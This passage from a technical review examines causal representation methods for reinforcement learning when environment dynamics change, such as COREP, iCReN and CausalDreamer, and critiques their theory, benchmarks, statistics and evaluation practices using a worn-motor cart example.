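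This graph would handle the fan beside the track well, because the cart's position determines whether the fan affects it. It wouldn't handle a hidden motor failure, because a healthy cart and a broken one can have the same position and velocity, and the rule would then assign both to the same meta state. In this work, the active arrows change but the environment's underlying rules stay fixed.

In *On the Identifiability of Regime-Switching Models with Multi-Lag Dependencies*, Balsells-Rodas, Matsui and colleagues (2026) study regimes that depend on time instead of the visible state. A regime is a hidden condition with its own dynamics, like a mode in the earlier models. They prove that the number of regimes and the dynamics of each can be recovered from unlabeled data if the noise is normally distributed and some further conditions hold. If the cart repeatedly starts a step at v = 2 under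 full command, its next velocities cluster around 2.8 when the motor is healthy and around 2.3 when it is worn. Only one combination of bell curves produces that distribution. Under additional conditions, the result extends to hidden variables and to a separate causal graph for each regime. They applied their method to financial data, climate data and recordings of brain activity, but did not test control.

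### Using change to find hidden variables

Non-stationarity is an obstacle, but it can also help identify the right variables. The logger described earlier records x = p + v and y = p − v instead of position p and velocity v. If random disturbances affect p and v independently and with equal variance, the disturbances in x and y are uncorrelated too, so x and y also look like good variables. If winter gusts then quadruple the variance of the disturbances to v, those in x and y become correlated, while those in p and v remain uncorrelated. Comparing the seasons therefore shows that p and v are the natural pair.

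*Causal Representation Learning with Instantaneous and Lagged Relations via Nonstationarity* (Yamada, Morioka and Kawahara, October 2026) gives a general result of this kind. Its method, iCReN, takes observations that mix several hidden variables, along with a label such as the season or the time. In one version, a network learns to predict each observation's label from the data. Since only the noise differs between labels, the network has to isolate the noise in each hidden variable. Under stated conditions, the method recovers the hidden variables and the arrows between them, though the variables come out in arbitrary order and each may be on a different, possibly nonlinear scale. It also covers effects within a time step, which FANS-RL rules out.

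On synthetic data with five hidden variables and 256 environments, the variables iCReN recovered had an average correlation of 0.951 with the true ones, compared with 0.764 for the next best method. For arrows within a time step, iCReN scored 0.950 on a measure that combines missed and false arrows, where 1 is perfect. The only competing method that could estimate these arrows scored 0.225.

The real-world tests measured only forecasting, because nobody knows the true hidden variables in real data. iCReN predicted how people would move on a treadmill, at a speed left out of training, with an error of 42.1 millimeters half a second ahead, compared with 43.4 for the next best method. In weather forecasts, it had the lowest error in five of eight regions.

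For a worn motor, the main limitation is that iCReN allows only the noise to change. The functions that connect the variables must stay the same, but a falling gain changes one of them. The method also needs an observed label that corresponds to the changes, and its guarantee excludes linear systems with effects within a time step. Yamada and colleagues did not test control, and their model has no actions.

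## Can one learned causal graph stay useful through every change?

FANS-RL can't represent an arrow that its masks rule out, and it needs the timing of abrupt changes in advance. COREP (Causal-Origin REPresentation), which Zhang and colleagues published in 2024, is designed to avoid both problems. It learns a graph meant to cover every version of the environment, without explicitly estimating what changed, and gives the policy a summary of the state computed with that graph.

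Zhang and colleagues argue that explicit models of change often require prior knowledge that nobody has. They also argue that a minor change in the dynamics can spread from variable to variable and become a large shift in what the agent observes, as happened on the worn cart. They therefore want to trace the change back to its "causal origin" implicitly, without any output that identifies the fault. On the cart, a successful representation would reflect the velocity mechanism, where the fault is, more than the growing error in position.

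### Sub-environments and their union

The theory treats a changing environment as a mixture of stationary sub-environments, each with its own masks. Suppose the cart has a normal sub-environment, one with a dead motor, and one with a fan beside the track. With the inputs in the order (p, v, a), the masks for the next velocity are (0, 1, 1), (0, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 1), respectively. The environment is non-stationary because the mixture changes over time.

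The model also has hidden states, which evolve along with the visible ones, and a hidden label for the current sub-environment. Such a label can produce misleading correlations. Suppose the label is the season, and in winter the cart starts more slowly and its grease is thicker. Over the year, low starting speeds then correlate with thick grease, although neither causes the other.

A maximal ancestral graph (MAG) can show this without including the label. An arrow u → v means that u causes v, possibly through other variables. A two-headed edge u ↔ v means that neither causes the other but a hidden common cause links them, as with starting speed and grease. The graph cannot contain a loop of arrows, or a two-headed edge between a variable and one of its causes. "Maximal" means that any two variables without an edge between them are independent once some set of the other variables is held constant.

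COREP's union graph contains every edge that appears in the MAG of at least one sub-environment. For the cart, it includes the arrow from command to velocity, which is absent when the motor is dead, and the arrow from position to velocity, which only the fan creates.

Zhang and colleagues prove that this union is itself a MAG (Proposition 3.2). This isn't true of every collection of graphs, because combining them can create a loop. For example, when a vehicle goes uphill the motor might drive the wheel, and when the vehicle goes downhill the wheel might drive the motor, both within a single time step. In the paper's equations, variables affect each other only from one step to the next, so the arrows point the same way in every sub-environment. The proof uses an ordering in which causes always come before their effects and variables joined by a two-headed edge have no order between them.

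The proposition establishes what kind of graph the union is, but not that data would determine this graph or that COREP finds it. Independence tests could in principle reveal which edges are missing, but some nodes are hidden states, which can't be tested directly, and COREP runs no such tests. The identifiability theorem for FANS-RL does show that data can determine the graph, but it assumes that the graph never changes.

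A union graph also becomes less informative as it grows. If each sub-environment contained a random fifth of all possible arrows, the union of five would contain 67 percent of them and the union of ten 89 percent. Real sub-environments share most of their arrows, so their union should grow more slowly. But even a correct union graph doesn't show which arrows are active now. For example, the cart's union graph is the same whether or not the motor works.

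### From the state to the policy

At each training step, COREP processes a batch of states as follows:

1. A neural network turns each state into N nodes with several features each. Cart-pole gets 4 nodes with 16 features, and the four-legged robot gets 16 nodes with 32.
2. The system multiplies the features of every pair of nodes to measure their similarity. If X is the table of features, the weighted adjacency matrix is A = softmax(XXᵀ ⊙ (1 − I)). The factor (1 − I) sets each node's similarity to itself to zero, and the softmax turns each row into positive weights that add up to 1.
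3. Two graph attention networks (GATs) read the nodes and the matrix. A GAT recomputes each node as a weighted combination of its neighbors' features, and learns how much attention to give each neighbor. The core GAT is meant to hold the stable part of the graph and trains only after a significant change. The general GAT trains all the time and is meant to capture what the core misses.
4. A variational autoencoder compresses the combined output of both GATs into a short hidden vector h, from which a decoder reconstructs the state.
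5. The policy receives the state and h, and chooses an action. PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, trains it.

The total loss adds up five terms:

L = L_policy + 0.1 · L_guide + 0.001 · (L_MAG + L_sparsity + L_VAE)

L_policy is the PPO loss, and L_guide belongs to the mechanism that controls the core GAT. L_MAG penalizes differences between the weights in opposite directions between two nodes. L_sparsity penalizes the sum of all weights, and L_VAE trains the autoencoder.

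In these formulas, h depends only on the current state, so a cart at p = 10 and v = 2 gets the same distribution of h whether its motor is healthy or worn. VariBAD's hidden vector can differ between the two cases because it summarizes past experience. With COREP as written, h can reflect a change only if the change is visible in the current observation. Otherwise, the policy has to adapt through further training. The implementation may differ from the formulas, since Zhang and colleagues built parts of their code on VariBAD's.

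The matrix A also depends on the state, so the "stable" graph varies from one state to the next even when the core GAT is frozen. The network that produces the nodes also keeps training.

### When the core network trains

COREP uses the temporal-difference (TD) error to decide when to release the core GAT. This error compares the estimated value of a state with what the agent finds one step later:

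δ = r + γ · V(s') − V(s)

Suppose a state has an estimated value of 50, the agent receives a reward of 1, and the next state has an estimated value of 48. With γ = 0.97, as in these experiments, δ is 1 + 0.97 × 48 − 50 = −2.44, so the step went worse than expected. A change in the dynamics can make such errors larger because the old value estimates are no longer accurate.

The algorithm stores the latest 2,000 errors and computes their mean μ and standard deviation σ. If the average of the most recent fraction of these errors lies outside μ ± 1.96σ, the algorithm trains the core GAT. Otherwise, it keeps the GAT's weights fixed.

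A range of 1.96 standard deviations either side of the mean contains about 95 percent of individual values if they are normally distributed, but an average varies much less. The published list of settings omits the size of the recent share. If it is 10 percent, the recent average covers 200 errors, and if those errors are independent, its standard deviation is σ/√200, where σ is the standard deviation of a single error. The average would have to move about 28 of these standard errors to leave the range, whereas statisticians usually treat a move of two standard errors as notable.

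The test is even stricter if μ and σ include the recent errors, because a shift in those errors then also increases σ. In this example, the recent errors would have to shift by 2.9 times the standard deviation of the earlier ones to trigger it. If recent errors made up more than about 21 percent of the buffer, no shift could trigger the test, however large.

The errors are probably not independent, because they come from the same value network and similar data. That would make their average fluctuate more and the core GAT train more often than this calculation implies. But the agent's own learning would cause many of those triggers, since TD errors also change as the value estimates improve. Positive and negative errors can also cancel in the average, so a disturbance that alternately helps and hurts the agent may go unnoticed.

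### Which arrows can the matrix show?

A two-node version of COREP could have one node for a cart's position and one for its velocity. The true graph has an arrow only from velocity to position. In XXᵀ, the similarity of position to velocity equals that of velocity to position. With two nodes, the softmax then gives both directions the same weight, so the matrix can't show which variable affects the other.

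With more nodes, the two directions can differ, but only because each row is divided by its own total. Since each row must add up to 1, every node must also have about the same total outgoing influence, even if it represents a variable that affects nothing else.

The penalty L_MAG makes this worse. It pushes the two weights between each pair of variables toward equality, which is right for two-headed edges but wrong for ordinary arrows, because they are not symmetric. It would penalize a matrix with the cart's correct one-way arrow, but not a matrix with equal weights.

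With a factor of only 0.001, the penalty evidently had little effect. In the learned cart-pole matrix for the core GAT, the weight from node 2 to node 3 is 0.95, while the weight from node 3 to node 2 is 0.00. The formula for A doesn't allow this much asymmetry in any single state. Under that formula, the weights around any loop of three nodes must have the same product in both directions. In the published matrix, the product is 0.55 from node 1 to 2 to 3 and back to 1, but almost zero in the other direction. The plots may therefore show attention weights, which have no such restriction, or averages over many states.

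A simpler problem is that the sparsity penalty is constant, so it can't make the graph sparser. All weights are positive and every row adds up to 1, so the sum of all entries always equals the number of nodes. With four nodes it is 4, whether each node has one strong link or three weak ones.

Even an ideal matrix would not be the union graph in the theory. A network learns each node as a mixture of state variables, so node 2 need not be the velocity or any other physical quantity. The nodes all describe the same time step, while the theory's arrows run from one step to the next. The matrix also has no node for the action.

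Zhang and colleagues defend the gap between their theory and their method. They describe the causal interpretation mainly as a theoretical insight that the algorithm uses only approximately, and they don't require anyone to split a real environment into sub-environments. This is a reasonable way to design an algorithm, but it means higher returns would support the design without confirming the causal explanation.

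In the learned matrices for three tasks, the core GAT concentrates its weight on a few links, while the general GAT spreads its weight more widely. In cart-pole, for example, node 3 sends 0.98 of its weight to node 1 in the core GAT and 0.79 in the general one. This fits the intended roles of the two GATs, but it doesn't show that the links are causal.

Checking that requires a system whose true graph is known. Yamada and colleagues ran such a check on iCReN, and chose which stage of training to evaluate without using the true graph. They also removed the method's two penalty terms, separately and together, and the accuracy of the recovered graph did not consistently fall. So a penalty meant to improve a causal graph may contribute little, which is hard to notice if one measures only returns.

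### Results on twelve control tasks

Zhang and colleagues tested COREP on twelve simulated tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, including swinging up a pole, reaching for a target, swimming and walking. Training lasted from 2 million steps for cart-pole to 10 million for the four-legged robot, with five random seeds per task. They compared COREP with VariBAD, FN-VAE and plain PPO, and with an oracle as an upper reference. All methods trained their policies with PPO and the same settings, which makes the comparison more even but meant replacing the SAC that Feng and colleagues had originally used with FN-VAE.

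In the learning curves, COREP outperformed the three competing methods on all twelve tasks, and PPO did worst. COREP's lead was largest on Hopper Stand, the two swimming tasks, Finger Spin, Fish Upright and Quadruped Walk. FN-VAE came close to COREP on the four simplest tasks, but it did worse than even VariBAD on Finger Spin and Quadruped Walk.

The paper gives numerical returns for only six tasks, in a test of how much the loss weights matter. The maximum possible return is 1,000.

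| Task | COREP | COREP with guide weight 0.001 | FN-VAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole Swingup | 743 ± 21 | 718 ± 32 | 710 ± 65 |
| Reacher Easy | 965 ± 17 | 929 ± 26 | 913 ± 39 |
| Reacher Hard | 947 ± 23 | 937 ± 26 | 928 ± 22 |
| Cup Catch | 878 ± 19 | 858 ± 19 | 851 ± 32 |
| Cheetah Run | 651 ± 44 | 623 ± 49 | 607 ± 75 |
| Hopper Stand | 646 ± 26 | 628 ± 28 | 581 ± 47 |

COREP's lead over FN-VAE ranges from 2 percent on Reacher Hard to 11 percent on Hopper Stand. If the ± values are standard deviations over five seeds, only the leads on Reacher Easy and Hopper Stand would be statistically significant at the 5 percent level. Stronger evidence would have to come from the harder tasks, for which there are only curves.

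Reducing the guide weight from 0.1 to 0.001 lowered the returns by 1 to 4 percent. Zhang and colleagues count this as low sensitivity because COREP still did better than FN-VAE, but on five of the six tasks the change removed more than half of COREP's lead over FN-VAE. This could mean that the guide matters. However, the drop may be noise, since changing the weight of the other three penalties tenfold also lowered most returns by a few percent.

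The ablations tested versions of COREP with parts removed, using three training runs per setting. One version kept only the autoencoder, and others lacked the autoencoder, the guide, one of the two graph penalties, or the second GAT. Every version was tested with disturbances that varied within episodes, across episodes, or both. On cart-pole, even the version without any of COREP's own parts kept more than 85 percent of the full system's return. On the six-joint swimming task, some versions lost roughly a third.

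The ablations therefore suggest that the added networks help on harder tasks. They don't show that the graph is the reason, because no version replaced the two GATs with an ordinary network of the same size. If the formula matches the code, the sparsity penalty is constant, so removing it can change the results only by chance. Any difference in that ablation would then give an idea of how much results from three trials vary.

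Zhang and colleagues also varied the strength of the disturbance from 0.2 to 1.8 times its normal level. COREP's returns changed less than those of the other methods. On cart-pole, though, plain PPO still earned at least about 84 percent of COREP's normal return at every strength, so the disturbance on that task was evidently mild.

Scaling the method up is an acknowledged limitation. A cart-pole trial took 12 hours on a machine with two graphics cards, and a trial with the 15-joint swimmer took 36 hours. The adjacency matrix also has N² entries for N nodes, so doubling the number of nodes quadruples its size.

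### A disturbance with no local origin

The largest mismatch is between COREP's motivation and the disturbance in these tests. With t for the step and i for the episode, the equation is

s' = f(s, a) · ( 1 + α_d · [ c₁ cos(c₂t) + c₃ sin(c₄i) ] )

where f(s, a) is the normal next state, α_d sets the strength, and the c's set the size and speed of the waves. The factor in parentheses multiplies every state variable equally.

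Suppose the factor is 1.1 and the cart is coasting at p = 10 and v = 2. Its next state would normally be (12, 1.8), but the disturbance makes it (13.2, 1.98). Both variables change by 10 percent at once, so the change can't be traced to a single faulty mechanism, as it could with the worn motor.

The disturbance doesn't add or remove arrows either. Multiplying the next velocity by 1.1 doesn't change which variables it depends on, so the union of all the graphs is the ordinary graph.

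The toy example that Zhang and colleagues use to explain their theory has the same feature. It has two state variables, each of which affects only its own next value, and the disturbance changes only the strength of these two effects. They represent these strengths as time-varying masks, which therefore contain arbitrary numbers instead of zeros and ones. The algorithm's adjacency formula is designed to leave out links from a node to itself, which are the only links between state variables in this example.

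The paper is also inconsistent about where the disturbance enters. In the equation, it is part of the dynamics, but according to the appendix, the researchers added it to the observations. The instructions in Zhang and colleagues' code release give one command for each task and don't resolve the inconsistency.

*Observation Disruptor*, part of the robustness-testing toolkit Robust Gymnasium, illustrates the second possibility. It gives the policy an altered version of the true state, while the environment continues from the true state. Suppose the cart is at rest at p = 10 and the factor stays at 1.1. If the disturbance is in the dynamics, the cart is at 11 after one step and at 25.9 after ten. If it is only in the observations, the agent sees 11 at every step while the cart stays at 10, unless the policy reacts to the wrong reading and moves it. Either way, the disturbance does not accumulate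 through the physics by itself.

A disturbance in the observations could also be very easy to recognize. In the Control Suite, the cart-pole observation includes the cosine and sine of the pole's angle, whose squares normally add up to 1. If the disturbance scales both by the same factor, the agent can calculate the factor's size from a single observation. A representation without memory might still help by using this relationship, though nobody has tested whether COREP does.

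All twelve tasks use the same equation, so the experiments don't show how COREP would handle a worn joint or a newly installed fan. A fault in a single mechanism that clearly changes the physics would test the claim about causal origins much more directly.

### Keeping only what stays the same

Other causal methods look for relations that hold in every training environment and ignore the rest. An invariant policy bases its actions only on these relations. An invariant state abstraction treats two states as the same if they differ only in details that don't matter in any of those environments.

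Suppose the cart has a camera. In one warehouse the floor near the target is red, and in another the red floor is at the far end of the track. A policy trained only in the first warehouse might learn to drive toward red. Across both warehouses, distance from the target reliably predicts the reward but color doesn't, so an invariant method would drop the color.

According to *Transferable Delay-Aware Reinforcement Learning via Implicit Causal Graph Modeling* (Zhao, Shi and colleagues, 2026), Mutti and colleagues used a similar idea for planning in 2023. They assumed that many environments share one sparse graph that doesn't change over time. Their method estimates this graph, uses it to learn a shared model of the dynamics, and plans in environments the agent has not seen. In another method that Zhao, Shi and colleagues review, researchers alter the colors and textures of training images so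 that a world model learns to ignore them.

This works well for floor colors but not for a motor that wears. No combination of position, velocity and command predicts the next velocity in the same way for a healthy and a worn cart. The relation becomes invariant only if the model also includes the gain. An agent that discards every varying relation would keep the position equation and lose the effect of its own commands, which it needs to control the cart. COREP's union graph avoids that loss, but it also keeps relations that held in only one environment, and the agent can't tell from the graph when to rely on them.

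A third option is to find out where the environment changed and update only the affected part of the model. *Towards Generalizable Reinforcement Learning via Causality-Guided Self-Adaptive Representations* (Yang and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called CSR. CSR first determines whether a change affects the distributions of existing variables or the set of variables itself. It then locates the change and fine-tunes its causal model. In tests on CartPole and several video games, CSR needed only a few samples to adapt and outperformed the methods it was compared with. Unlike COREP, it relies on identifying the change correctly, so the difficulty of telling different faults apart matters again.

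### An implicit graph for delayed observations

CausalDreamer, which Zhao and colleagues introduced in May 2026, also learns a graph without running independence tests. It is a world model in the style of DreamerV3 for environments where the effects of actions appear after random delays. It divides the observation into nodes, for example one for all positions and one for all velocities. The nodes exchange information over several rounds, and learned weights determine how much each node influences the others. These weights form the "implicit causal graph".

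The model exchanges information between the graph's nodes only when it uses a new observation to correct its estimate of the current state. To predict the next state, it averages all the nodes, combines the average with recent actions in a single recurrent network, and predicts each node from the result. The agent therefore does not use the graph when it trains its policy on imagined futures. As in COREP, the links connect parts of one observation, not causes with their later effects.

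In the main test, the agent received each observation one to five steps late, with the delay chosen at random each time. On eight control tasks, averaged over five seeds, CausalDreamer generally did best both with and without delays, and DreamerV3 came second. CWM, which learns an explicit causal graph using independence tests, was the weakest overall. Zhao and colleagues suggest that its graph was unstable and that errors accumulated in its predictions.

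Random delays are a particular problem for explicit graphs because they disrupt the order in which the agent observes events. At step 10, the agent might receive the observation from step 9, and at step 11 the one from step 6. A method that assumes causes always appear before their effects could then draw an arrow in the wrong direction.

CausalDreamer handles delays with a second set of weights, computed from the previous state, that estimate which of the last few actions is now taking effect. But the experiment draws each delay independently, so the previous state contains no information about the next delay, and the weights can't track it. None of the ablations removed these weights, so their contribution is unknown.

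One ablation replaced the exchange between nodes with the ordinary network that DreamerV3 uses, and performance fell on most tasks. Another compared four ways of dividing the observation into nodes. Division by physical meaning worked best or nearly best, but equal chunks that ignored meaning worked almost as well. Giving each joint its own node was worse, and giving each number its own node was worst. The benefit therefore probably comes from processing the observation in moderately large pieces rather than from finding the true causal variables.

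The agent also usually learned a new task faster if it had first trained on an easier or harder task with the same robot, such as standing or running, than if it started from scratch. But only the goal changed in these tests. The robot's dynamics stayed the same, and the delays followed one fixed distribution throughout. CausalDreamer's graph has therefore proved useful when observations arrive late and when goals change, but these experiments don't test whether it stays useful when the dynamics change.

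## How well have the causal methods been tested?

FANS-RL and COREP both penalize arrows, which makes sense only if each variable has few direct causes. In *Dynamic Sparsity*, Pandaram, Hollenstein and colleagues (2025) checked whether this holds in eight simulated control tasks, five of which are also among COREP's twelve test tasks.

### Are the dynamics sparse?

Pandaram and colleagues used a differentiable simulator, so a program can compute exactly how much each variable in the next state would change if a current variable or a command changed slightly. They trained a policy for each task, added noise to its actions, recorded a million steps and computed the full matrix of these sensitivities, the Jacobian, along the way. They counted an entry as zero if its size was below 10⁻¹², to allow for rounding errors.

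An arrow is missing only if its derivative is zero in every state. If a fan blows across one stretch of the cart's track, position affects velocity there, but the derivative is zero everywhere else. Nobody can check every state, so the number of derivatives that stayed zero throughout the recordings is an upper limit on the number of missing arrows.

| Task | State variables | Entries that stayed zero | Share |
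|---|---|---|---|
| Ball in Cup | 8 | 0 of 64 | 0% |
| Cartpole Balance | 4 | 0 of 16 | 0% |
| Finger Spin | 6 | 0 of 36 | 0% |
| Finger Turn Easy | 6 | 0 of 36 | 0% |
| Cheetah Run | 18 | 17 of 324 | 5.25% |
| Walker Run | 18 | 17 of 324 | 5.25% |
| Swimmer (six links) | 16 | 30 of 256 | 11.72% |
| Reacher Hard | 4 | 3 of 16 | 18.75% |

The few zeros probably come from symmetry. A cheetah runs the same way wherever it is on the track, so its forward position should affect none of the other 17 variables, which gives exactly 17 zeros. The swimmer has two such coordinates, which gives 2 × 15 = 30 zeros.

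Apart from that, almost every variable affects almost every other within one step. This is partly because rigid links connect the joints, so a torque at one joint accelerates the others. It is also because many simulators update the velocity first and then use the new velocity to update the position. Simulated this way, the cart would follow p' = p + 0.9v + g·a, and its command would affect the position in the same step.

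Commands had even wider effects than state variables did. In all eight tasks, every command affected every state variable in at least some of the recorded states. A weakened motor can therefore change the equation for every state variable. Such a fault is local in the hardware but not among the state variables, which FANS-RL's masks describe.

These counts don't show how large the effects are. An entry of 10⁻⁹ counts as an arrow, although changing the cause by one unit would change the effect by only a billionth of a unit, which a controller can safely ignore. FANS-RL's penalty removes arrows that barely improve the predictions, so it may find a useful sparse approximation of a dense system. The measurements are therefore stronger evidence against the claim that the true graph is sparse than against the practice of learning a sparse one.

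The choice of tasks also matters, because each has a single connected body and at most one object to move. Ten copies of the original cart on separate tracks would have a Jacobian with 400 entries, only 30 of them nonzero. The Jacobian for a room full of separate objects could be similarly sparse.

### Graphs that change with the state

Many entries were zero only some of the time, often depending on contact. In Ball in Cup, where a string ties the ball to the cup, many entries were zero while the string was slack, and far fewer were zero when it tightened or the ball landed in the cup. The finger tasks had fewer zeros while the finger was pushing the object. In each task, the share of zeros took only a few values, and most entries stayed zero or nonzero for several steps at a time.

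This is a problem for a method with one fixed graph, which must either keep every arrow that matters during contact, making the graph dense, or leave out arrows that sometimes matter. It is less of a problem for methods that use different graphs in different states, such as the Meta-Causal Graph. Pandaram and colleagues conclude that sparsity is worth modeling, but only if it can depend on the state.

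Such graphs are hard to learn. Some methods infer the arrows from the derivatives of a learned dynamics model. Pandaram and colleagues trained an ordinary network with two layers of 512 units to predict the next state, and counted its derivatives as zero if they were below 10⁻⁶. The network's derivatives had far fewer zeros than the simulator's, even when it was also trained to match the true derivatives. Penalizing all derivatives produced more zeros but worse predictions. Penalizing only those that should be zero didn't harm the predictions, but it requires knowing in advance which ones they are.

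Contact also makes it harder to recognize a fault from missing arrows. A dead motor removes arrows, but arrows also disappear when a healthy cheetah's foot leaves the ground. A detector would have to learn which arrows normally appear and disappear during a stride.

### What do the usual benchmarks measure?

COREP's disturbance multiplies the whole state by a smooth wave, and most of the changes in the FANS-RL experiments followed sine waves. When the wave is slow, the dynamics barely change from one step to the next, and the pattern repeats. An agent can do well by predicting the wave or by using a single policy that works across its range. Neither approach helps much with sudden, unpredictable changes, such as a belt slipping.

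Some newer benchmarks include abrupt and local changes. *Overcoming Non-stationary Dynamics with Evidential Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025) changes the floor's friction every 500,000 steps for two simulated robots. In its "paralysis" tasks, it changes the torque the leg joints can produce, which is much like wearing out the cart's motor. *AbideGym* (2025) resizes the environment during an episode. This is a structural change, like suddenly lengthening the cart's track, which no new value of the motor gain could describe.

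How agents are scored matters as much as which changes they are tested on. *Overcoming Non-stationary Dynamics* uses the average return over training and the final return, and neither measures how long an agent performed poorly after each change.

An agent can recover slowly from a change in the dynamics and still have a higher average reward than one that recovers quickly. Suppose two agents run for 1,000 steps and the dynamics change halfway. One earns a reward of 0.9 per step, except for 10 steps after the change when it earns nothing. The other earns 1 per step but gets nothing for 100 steps after the change. Their totals are 891 and 900, so the agent that took ten times as long to recover scores higher. When changes are rarer, slow recovery affects the average even less.

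Run and Ding recommend also reporting the return over a fixed period after each change. Over the first 100 steps, the two agents earn 81 and 0. They also suggest measuring how quickly an agent readapts when an old condition returns, and how much its return falls when someone adds outdated records to its context.

Recovery time needs a careful definition. *Tracking Drift* (2026) measures how long performance takes to regain its level from before the change, as a share of all training steps. Its method, which adjusts how randomly the policy acts as the environment changes, reduced the average recovery time over 12 tasks from 13.96 to 7.74 percent with SAC and from 12.12 to 8.43 percent with PPO. The method uses no causal graph, so a causal method should be able to beat it. This measure of recovery has a problem, though, because a robot with a permanently weaker motor may never regain its old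 level, however well it adapts. Run and Ding avoid this by proposing the best possible return under the new dynamics as the target, but researchers then have to find or estimate that return.

### Results from NS-Gym

In the NS-Gym toolkit, one function sets when a parameter changes and another sets how. For example, Keplinger and colleagues describe a cart-pole task in which the pole's mass grows by 0.1 at every step and gravity changes by a random amount every third step. Users can also adjust the force that pushes the cart to simulate a worn motor. The toolkit can estimate how harmful a change is by taking policies trained before the change and running them in the new environment.

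Keplinger and colleagues compared five planning methods with DDQN, a standard algorithm that learns action values. The table shows the average reward per episode in cart-pole when the pole's mass changed continuously. With notification, the planners received an up-to-date model of the dynamics.

| Method | Without notification | With notification |
|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo tree search | 149.0 | 702.7 |
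| Tree search combined with a learned policy (best version) | 109.4 | 1,392.2 |
| AlphaZero | 251.5 | 203.7 |
| DDQN | 96.0 | 100.8 |

Knowing the current dynamics greatly helped two of the planners, but DDQN, which doesn't plan, hardly benefited. AlphaZero did worse with the correct model, as did plain tree search on the slippery grid of Frozen Lake, where it scored 0.15 instead of 0.24. Keplinger and colleagues conclude that notification generally helps, but in these results the benefit depends on both the method and the task.

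None of the methods in this benchmark learns a causal graph. The scores are also totals for whole episodes, so they don't show how quickly any method recovered.

### What would a fair test look like?

Experimenters can test a causal method by halving the strength of one knee motor in a simulated robot at a moment the agent can't predict. Because they know what broke, they can check whether the method locates the fault, and measure separately how long it takes to detect the fault and to recover.

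Causal methods should mainly be compared with a recurrent policy that has the same number of parameters, the same training data and no graph. In *Recurrent Model-Free RL Can Be a Strong Baseline for Many POMDPs*, Ni, Eysenbach and Salakhutdinov (2021) found that researchers often reported poor results for recurrent policies, but that careful choices of architecture and settings improved them. Their version learned faster and ended with better performance than specialized methods in 18 of 21 environments. Beating a poorly tuned recurrent policy may therefore be only weak evidence for a causal method.

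A policy that receives the motor's true strength as an input, like the informed agent in the FANS-RL experiments, shows how much an agent could gain by identifying the fault. If it does no better than the recurrent policy, the task can't show whether a causal method identifies the fault well enough to help.

Researchers could test whether the arrows matter by shuffling them, keeping their number the same, and retraining the system. On the cart, a shuffled graph might cut the command off from the velocity, and a planner that used it would fail at once. If a robot's returns stayed the same after shuffling, the benefit would have to come from something else, such as the additional network layers. This test needs a system with many missing arrows, because shuffling barely changes a graph that already has almost every possible arrow.

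Finally, the test needs enough training runs. If two methods' average returns differ by one standard deviation across seeds, detecting the difference with 80 percent probability takes about 17 seeds per method. If they differ by half a standard deviation, it takes about 64. Tests of deep reinforcement learning often use five or ten seeds.

### Independent comparisons

No published comparison appears to meet all these conditions. The closest for COREP is in *Wavelet Predictive Representations for Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning*, by a different team (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025). They tested COREP, SAC and RL² (a recurrent policy without a graph) alongside their own method, WISDOM. WISDOM, which also has no causal graph, infers a description of the task at every step and separates slow trends in these descriptions from rapid fluctuations.

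The table shows the percentage of successful attempts in eight robot-arm tasks, averaged over six seeds. The target moved without notice, on average every 60 steps.

| Task | SAC | RL² | COREP | WISDOM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Door-Unlock | 1.7 | 5.8 | 67.5 | 91.6 |
| Faucet-Close | 98.3 | 81.0 | 98.0 | 99.9 |
| Button-Press | 62.8 | 39.8 | 96.8 | 99.4 |
| Door-Lock | 62.7 | 70.7 | 98.7 | 99.7 |
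| Door-Close | 100.0 | 81.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Plate-Slide | 50.0 | 56.9 | 64.2 | 96.5 |
| Handle-Press | 61.3 | 94.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Plate-Slide-Back | 90.0 | 79.2 | 43.0 | 90.6 |

COREP beat RL² on seven of the eight tasks, which is good evidence that it can work well outside its creators' own experiments. Only the goal changed in these tasks, so the result doesn't show that COREP traces changes in the dynamics to their origin. WISDOM, which doesn't use a graph, matched or beat COREP on every task, although Wang and colleagues had an obvious interest in tuning their own method well.

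The results also varied greatly between seeds. COREP averaged 67.5 percent on Door-Unlock with a reported spread of 46 points, about what six runs would produce if four almost always succeeded and two almost always failed. Wang and colleagues label this spread a standard error, but the standard error of six success rates between 0 and 100 percent can't exceed about 22 points, so the reported figure is probably a standard deviation.

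Wang and colleagues also tested changing dynamics, including changes to joint damping in a simulated runner and to meals in a simulation of diabetes patients. COREP's advantage over other methods was smaller on the MuJoCo movement tasks, which include the runner, than on the robot-arm tasks. Wang and colleagues attribute this to simpler relationships between variables in the movement tasks. It could also mean that COREP follows a moving goal better than it handles changed physics.

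Nguyen and Huynh come closer to the fair test in other respects. They tested known motor faults with five seeds and measured detection and return separately. On the four-legged Ant, a competing method called Bandit-QCD detected only 6 percent of the faults, far fewer than their own method, but its normalized return was slightly higher (0.977 against 0.973). Detection rate therefore can't be used as a substitute for return. Their comparison includes neither a causal-graph method nor a recurrent policy.

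### CausalNav

*CausalNav* (Zhang, Goel and Ahmad, August 2026) directly tests whether a more accurate causal graph leads to better control. The method learns which variables affect which, then uses this graph to simulate short sequences of actions and guide the policy. A reliability check is meant to block this guidance when the model's predictions are poor.

Zhang, Goel and Ahmad trained ten methods on cart-pole and on a pendulum with five possible torques. For testing, they multiplied the cart-pole's pole length and mass by 1.5, and the pendulum's mass by 1.5 and length by 1.25. The nine competitors included a recurrent model called GRU-World, a transformer and a simplified version of SOMBRL, a model-based method that favors uncertain options. The table shows average returns over ten seeds for four of the ten methods.

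| Method | Cart-pole, normal | Cart-pole, altered | Pendulum, normal | Pendulum, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 264.6 | 253.2 | −1,305.0 | −1,258.4 |
| GRU-World | 290.1 | 289.6 | −1,346.3 | −1,252.7 |
| SOMBRL | 384.4 | 354.6 | −1,286.9 | −1,224.1 |
| CausalNav | 372.2 | 366.5 | −1,202.4 | −1,218.8 |

CausalNav had the best average rank of all ten methods, but the new physics did little harm to most of them. GRU-World lost less than one point in cart-pole, and all nine competitors did better on the altered pendulum than on the normal one. These results therefore can't show much about how well the methods adapt. Training also lasted only 4,096 steps, about 20 pendulum episodes, and Zhang, Goel and Ahmad acknowledge that the methods' returns had not settled.

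CausalNav's lead over SOMBRL in the altered cart-pole was 12 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −77 to 101. With that much variation, it would take about 400 seeds to distinguish a true difference of 12 from zero.

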